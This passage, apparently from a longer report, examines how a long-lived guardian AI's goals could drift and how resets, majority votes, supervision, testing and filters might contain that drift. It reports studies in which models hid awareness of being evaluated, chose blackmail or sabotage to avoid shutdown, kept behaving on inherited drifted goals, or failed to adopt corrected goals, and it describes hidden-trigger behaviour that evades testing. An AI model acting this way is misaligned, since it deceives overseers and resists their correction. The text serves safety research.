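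The order of the arguments also matters, and ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. A judge who first reads about a past accident with such a vaccine may treat every later safety argument as an excuse, while one who reads the safety tests first may see the accident as a problem that engineers have solved.

The paper proposes starting many copies of the judge, giving them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and having them compare their conclusions. The copies can also advise on what to tell the others. According to the paper, this should remove much of the arbitrariness, but not all of it.

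Voting helps most when order has a modest effect. If 60% of the possible orders lead a judge to approve the vaccine, a majority of 101 judges with randomly chosen orders will approve it almost every time. Voting makes the verdict much more repeatable, but not necessarily more faithful to the founders. If every summary leaves out the same fact, all 101 judges will miss it. Whoever writes the summaries therefore has great influence over the guardian, even if they can't alter a single bit of the stored minds.

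If the judges still can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an imperfect option that is definitely not catastrophic. An institution that wants to avoid unfamiliar dilemmas altogether could also stop technological progress. Many institutions can settle for a safe middle option, but a guardian may not have one, since the vaccine could be either the disaster or the only way to prevent one.

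### Goals that refer to an outdated picture of the world

An AI system can also lose track of its goal when it learns that the world works differently from how its designers thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers a system whose goal assigns values to the states of a particular world model. If the system switches to a better model, those states may not exist in the new one. For example, the designers of a system that understands only classical physics might use the movement of atoms to define its goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. A quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the system has to translate its goal before it can pursue it.

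Designers could avoid this by defining the goal through the system's own sensor readings, which exist in every model. De Blanc rejects this approach because the designers care about the room, and the readings are only a proxy that the system might learn to manipulate.

In his worked example, the system believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares, and the problem is to decide where it should now stand.

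De Blanc's method matches each square in the new model to squares in the old one. A computer searches for the matching that makes the two models' predictions agree most closely, both about the effects of moving and about what the system will see. Each new square then gets the average value of the old squares it matches. The table shows his best result from ten searches. The last column applies the same matching to a different goal, standing on the third square from the left.

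| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the sensible answer of standing at the right-hand end. For the other goal, the system would go to the fourth square, which is correct if the designers wanted it one step from the right end but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In a corridor of four squares, these were the same place, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

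De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computing for large ones. He points out that people's pictures of the world change in similar ways, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when this happens. A stored human mind might therefore cope better than a formula, although two sensible people could still disagree about the third square.

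"Protect humanity" could contain many such hidden ambiguities. If everyone the founders knew had one body and one brain, the founders might never have specified whether the guardian should protect the body, the brain or the memories. A million years later, a person's body, brain and memories could be in three different places, and every copy of the goal would leave the same question open.

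## Goals that change while every computation is correct

A guardian AI could store every bit perfectly, run every program correctly and still come to pursue goals its founders never wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede in their Forethought paper that error correction doesn't prevent this value drift.

Suppose the guardian spends 50 years watching laboratories. It learns, correctly, that most alarms are false and that closing a laboratory can cause deaths by delaying medicines. It starts to give alarms less weight, which is reasonable, but it keeps going until it hardly cares about rare disasters. Every checksum still matches, and five copies with the same experience would agree.

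### Goals in a file and goals in everything

Some systems store their goals separately from their knowledge. In a simple chess program, a few lines of code define checkmate as a win, and the program can learn thousands of openings without altering those lines. If a guardian worked this way, storing redundant copies of its goal file would be enough to protect its goals.

Large language models don't store their goals in a separate file. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights, and the same weights encode a model's grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and whatever goals it has. Training a model on any subject can therefore change what it tries to do.

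A guardian of this kind could still store any number of copies of a complete snapshot of itself. The snapshot would preserve the original goals indefinitely, but the running guardian has to learn about new diseases and weapons, so it would soon differ from the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot would undo any drift in the guardian's goals, but it would also erase everything the guardian had learned since the snapshot was taken.

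Finnveden and colleagues list hunger and other physical states, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments as reasons why human goals change. Designers might be able to leave most of these out of a machine, but a guardian that has to cope with a changing world can't stop taking in new information. They therefore propose ways to keep an institution's goals stable even if individual AI systems inside it sometimes drift.

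### Resets and majority votes

One remedy is to reset each system to a well-tested state as often as its task allows. Suppose each day's experience has a 1 in a million chance of changing a system's goals. Without resets, the original goals would last about 2,700 years on average. With a reset every night, no change would last longer than a day, but over a billion years the system would still have the wrong goals on about 365,000 days, and a guardian can do a lot of damage in a day.

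Resets help more if drift builds up slowly, because each reset returns the system to its starting point before the danger grows. They don't help if a particular argument reliably changes the system's goals, because the same argument would change the reset version's goals too.

Resets also erase what the system has learned. A system that forgets everything each night can't investigate a laboratory for a year unless it leaves itself notes, and a version whose goals have drifted could pass its new goals on through those notes. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might have moral status too.

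A second remedy is to have several systems with slightly different backgrounds judge each case separately and follow the majority. In the same example, suppose there are five systems, all reset every night. The majority can be wrong only if at least three drift on the same day. If they drift independently, the chance of this happening in a billion years is about 1 in 270,000. But if one drift in a thousand comes from something that affects all five, such as a persuasive report that they all read, you would expect all five to drift together on about 365 days in that time.

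Voting removes random drift very well but removes almost none of the drift the systems share, as with the correlated errors of different AI models. Giving the systems more varied experience would make their failures more independent, but it would also make them disagree more often when none of them has failed.

Voting also needs a short list of options. Five systems that each design a defence against a new virus will probably produce five different designs, and none will have a majority. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that one or a few systems propose plans and the rest vote on whether each plan is safe. This keeps out dangerous plans, but the guardian might reject a brilliant one because most voters don't understand it.

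### Supervision and testing

Under the third remedy, versions of the AI that have changed less supervise versions that have changed more. For instance, an AI could spend years researching a family of viruses while copies of its earlier self, which have spent much less time on the subject, approve or reject each new design. The supervisors needn't judge every decision correctly as long as they can block the catastrophic ones.

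The supervisors' failures are partly independent of the researcher's, because they haven't had the experiences that might have changed its goals. But they come from the same original, so they share any blind spots it started with. If they study the researcher's reasons closely, those reasons could change their goals too, but otherwise the guardian can safely use only the discoveries they can judge from the outside.

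Suppose a harmful change reaches a supervisor once a century, and the supervisor misses one in a thousand. Over a billion years, 10,000 harmful changes would get through. Three independent supervisors with the same miss rate would reduce the expected number to 0.01. Three copies of one supervisor would still let through 10,000, because they would all miss the same changes.

Testing catches different errors. The institution can copy a system, put the copy in a simulated crisis and see what it does. This requires computing time more than competence, although the guardian might have to avoid building systems much cleverer than their testers. If a system passed a million realistic tests, the institution could be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 3 in a million such crises. Testers also can't create every situation. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an input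 that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. A system with hidden goals could behave well until it saw that input.

A system might also realise that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pre-release check of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers found these cases by training one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured something real about the activity.

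This is an early version of the transparency tools that Finnveden and colleagues hope will make up for the limits of testing. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build highly transparent AI. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

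The material that changed the tested system can also make its testers drift. According to the paper, a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm, and the institution would then reset everyone involved. This works unless the material affects every tester.

### Keeping dangerous ideas away

The last remedy addresses this problem. If an argument keeps changing the systems' goals, the institution can build weak AI filters that recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress.

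Of the remedies listed, this one works best against drift that affects every copy in the same way, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. A guardian has to understand new dangers, and the filter might block a correct argument that the guardian's current policy will get people killed. Any argument that gets past the filter can reach every copy, so the copies' failures aren't independent. Without new technology, people might also be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes it uninhabitable, which could happen in one to two billion years.

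Finnveden and colleagues think these remedies together would more likely than not let an institution practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That seems fair for random drift. The case is weaker for drift that affects every copy, because the only strong protection is to stop learning about the things that cause it.

### Can any error correction contain a learning system?

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry think no combination of error correction methods can ensure the long-term safety of advanced AI. In the online exchange about Shulman's space probes, Ellen argued that error-correcting codes couldn't work for an AI that keeps learning new code and acting on its surroundings.

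| Step in the objection | Support given in the exchange |
|---|---|
| Keeping an AI aligned means comparing its effects with some reference and correcting the differences, so it is a kind of error correction | Argued from how alignment methods work |
| A system can't both adapt freely and keep its new code in line with stored originals | Stated as a contradiction, with the reasons left to other documents |
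| Acting in a complex world introduces errors that nobody can detect and correct | Asserted, with the reasons left to other documents |
| General limits on error correction therefore rule out lasting safety | Asserted |
| A rival that lets its code mutate could outgrow the careful designs | Argued, though Ellen questions whether it would have an advantage |

Landry also compares a stored directive to one person in an auditorium trying to command 100,000 people who are shouting at each other. The analogy illustrates how an instruction could be weak inside a large learning system, but it doesn't prove that every instruction has to be weak.

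Shulman answered that Ellen had overstated the role of error-correcting codes in his argument. The codes are meant to keep the original programs available for eons so that the originals can evaluate later changes. Some of these evaluators would have learned more than others. Shulman added that learning might leave good or bad properties stable for other reasons, which he didn't give there.

The first step of the objection is reasonable if "error correction" means any kind of feedback, but then the known limits of error-correcting codes don't automatically apply. A thermostat corrects errors in this broad sense, and it keeps a house warm without predicting the weather. It fails if the house loses heat faster than the heater can supply it. To show that alignment must fail, Ellen and Landry would have to show that harmful changes will always exceed the system's ability to correct them, and the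 exchange contains only an assertion of this.

A guardian can learn and still be checked against a stored original if the original judges the guardian's behaviour instead of looking for matching code. A person can tell that a former friend has become cruel without comparing brain scans. The argument about rivals is also weaker for a guardian with uncontested control, which could stop anyone from launching a mutating competitor.

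Shulman's reply is also incomplete, because the original may be available but not competent to judge a million years of changes. Like the supervisors, it must choose how much to learn, and nothing in the exchange shows that there is always a safe amount.

Ellen and Landry show that storing the original goals well enough does not by itself ensure long-term stability, but they haven't shown that such stability is impossible. Shulman's reply doesn't defend the claim that storage is enough either.

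### A long chain of self-modifications

A guardian that improves its own design also risks failure each time it modifies itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that if a system modifies itself many times, even a small independent chance of failure at each step makes eventual failure likely.

Suppose the guardian rewrites itself once a century, or 10 million times in a billion years. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the guardian has a 37% chance of keeping them intact through 100 rewrites and about a 1 in 23,000 chance through 1,000. A 99% chance of keeping them intact through all 10 million requires a corruption chance of at most 1 in a billion per rewrite.

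If the 1% doubt is instead about the method of rewriting, either the method is sound and every rewrite succeeds, or it is flawed and the guardian fails. The chance of success is then the same 99% after 10 million rewrites as after one. A mathematical proof that each new version keeps the old goals could come close to this, because most of the remaining doubt would be about assumptions that all the proofs share.

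Designers usually want redundant copies to fail independently, because a system of copies running side by side fails only if enough of them fail together. The opposite is true for a chain of successive versions. A single failure can ruin every later version, so it is better for the risk to come from one uncertainty shared by all the versions than from millions of separate ones.

Current models already pass faults down such a chain. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two of a Gemini model's traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers didn't. Good traits can be passed on too, which would help a guardian that started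 out well. But the guardian would find it harder to remove a fault from its successors by screening what they learn.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Ben Goertzel, who earlier described the AI Nanny, proposes giving a self-modifying system a goal about how its goals may change, so that each modification tends to shrink earlier deviations rather than add to them.

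Suppose we could measure how far the guardian's goals are from a stable point, and each rewrite can move them by up to one unit. If every move is in the same direction, 10 million rewrites could take the goals 10 million units away. But if each rewrite first halves the existing distance, the goals never get more than two units away, no matter how many rewrites there are. Goertzel applies a more general version of this result, the contraction mapping theorem, to the probabilities of a system's possible states. The proofs are only sketches, and Goertzel doesn't expect the method to give absolute guarantees.

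The theorem also implies that repeating a contraction leads to the same stable point from every starting point. If the rule for changing goals satisfied the theorem's conditions exactly, a guardian that began with good goals and one that began with terrible goals would end up with the same ones. The founders would therefore have to make sure that the rule's stable point was the goals they wanted, because storing the starting goals safely wouldn't change where the guardian ended up.

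Goertzel also doubts the alternatives, such as unchangeable parts and having one AI guard another. An adaptable system could learn to work around its fixed parts, or bribe someone to alter them, and a group of AI guards is only as trustworthy as the guards' motives. Goertzel calls this doubt a "strong feeling" and gives only brief reasons for it, but it suggests that a guardian could learn to avoid obeying its goal file even if the file stayed uncorrupted.

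### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Messages from staff and clients then nudged the model toward the opposite aim without ordering it to change.

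All four models drifted to some extent. With a simple instruction to maximise profits, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the most drift possible. A more forceful instruction greatly reduced the scores.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for a while as a means to an end, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares.

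Text length didn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-chasing phase with one meaningless message of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that the models tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

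After 1,000 quiet years, a guardian would have a very long pattern of leaving laboratories alone. The models also drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. A supervisor that only blocks dangerous actions wouldn't detect that a guardian had stopped intervening.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and handed the fund and the full record to a newer model. Several newer models took on some of the drift. In the longest handover test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal but kept shares they should have sold.

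A guardian that is reset and then reads its predecessor's notes could pick up the wrong goal from them. In the experiment, the newer models picked up the wrong goal from a record of someone else's behaviour, even though their weights were untouched and their instructions still contained the correct goal. The effect varied with the task and the wording, and all of these models now have stronger successors, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a future guardian would behave.

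### The same weights in a new situation

Training can also fail to carry over from one situation to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in older Claude models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

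Training the model to advise *people* on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test, by contrast, didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits the researchers kept separate.

Lessons about giving advice can change what a model does when it is under threat itself. That is encouraging, because a guardian will meet situations that nobody trained it for, but bad lessons might spread just as far.

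But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Kutasov and colleagues had found that some methods generalize much better than others. They also caution that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

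Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. The weights were identical in both cases, so comparing checksums would have shown no difference. Two perfect copies of a guardian could similarly behave differently because one had a new title or was reading a different history of its own work.

What a model learns from training can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. A guardian that sent the same update to copies with different histories could therefore make their goals less alike.

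Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A guardian could use a similar method to detect whether its current work was slowly rewarding the wrong habits, provided someone had thought to measure the right trait.

### Preserving a goal that was wrong from the start

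All of these protections depend on the original goals being good. If there is a 5% chance that the founders gave the guardian a seriously flawed goal, making a million copies leaves that chance at 5%. Every vote and reset would help preserve the flaw, and supervisors based on the original version would treat an improvement as drift.

Leaving the guardian open to correction, a property that AI researchers call corrigibility, could let its rightful owners repair goals that have changed. But a system that holds firmly to its goals may also resist when those owners want to change them. Menon and colleagues raise this concern about agents that resist drift. In one test, they changed the goal in the system's own instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the version of Claude that reasoned before answering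 usually switched. It is unclear whether the models that failed had missed the change or ignored it.

Making the guardian more flexible doesn't always help either. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a trainer who teaches an agent what to do in some situations and hopes that its preferences will change enough for it to behave well in the rest. Flexible preferences help the trainer when the trainer knows which preferences the agent could end up with and the right ones are among them. Otherwise, they can do harm. For instance, the founders might correct a guardian by making it close three dangerous laboratories. It could learn to take pathogens more seriously or to distrust all biologists.

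The founders could allow corrections for a limited time and then lock the goals. Suppose the risk from flawed goals starts at 5%, four-fifths of the possible flaws would show up in the first century, and each year of openness carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone hijacks the guardian. A century of openness would be a good trade, because it would cut the risk from flawed goals to 1% while adding about a 1% risk of hijacking. Over 10,000 years of openness, the risk of hijacking would reach 63%. But if the goals are locked after a century, nobody can fix a flaw that first shows up in the guardian's millionth year.
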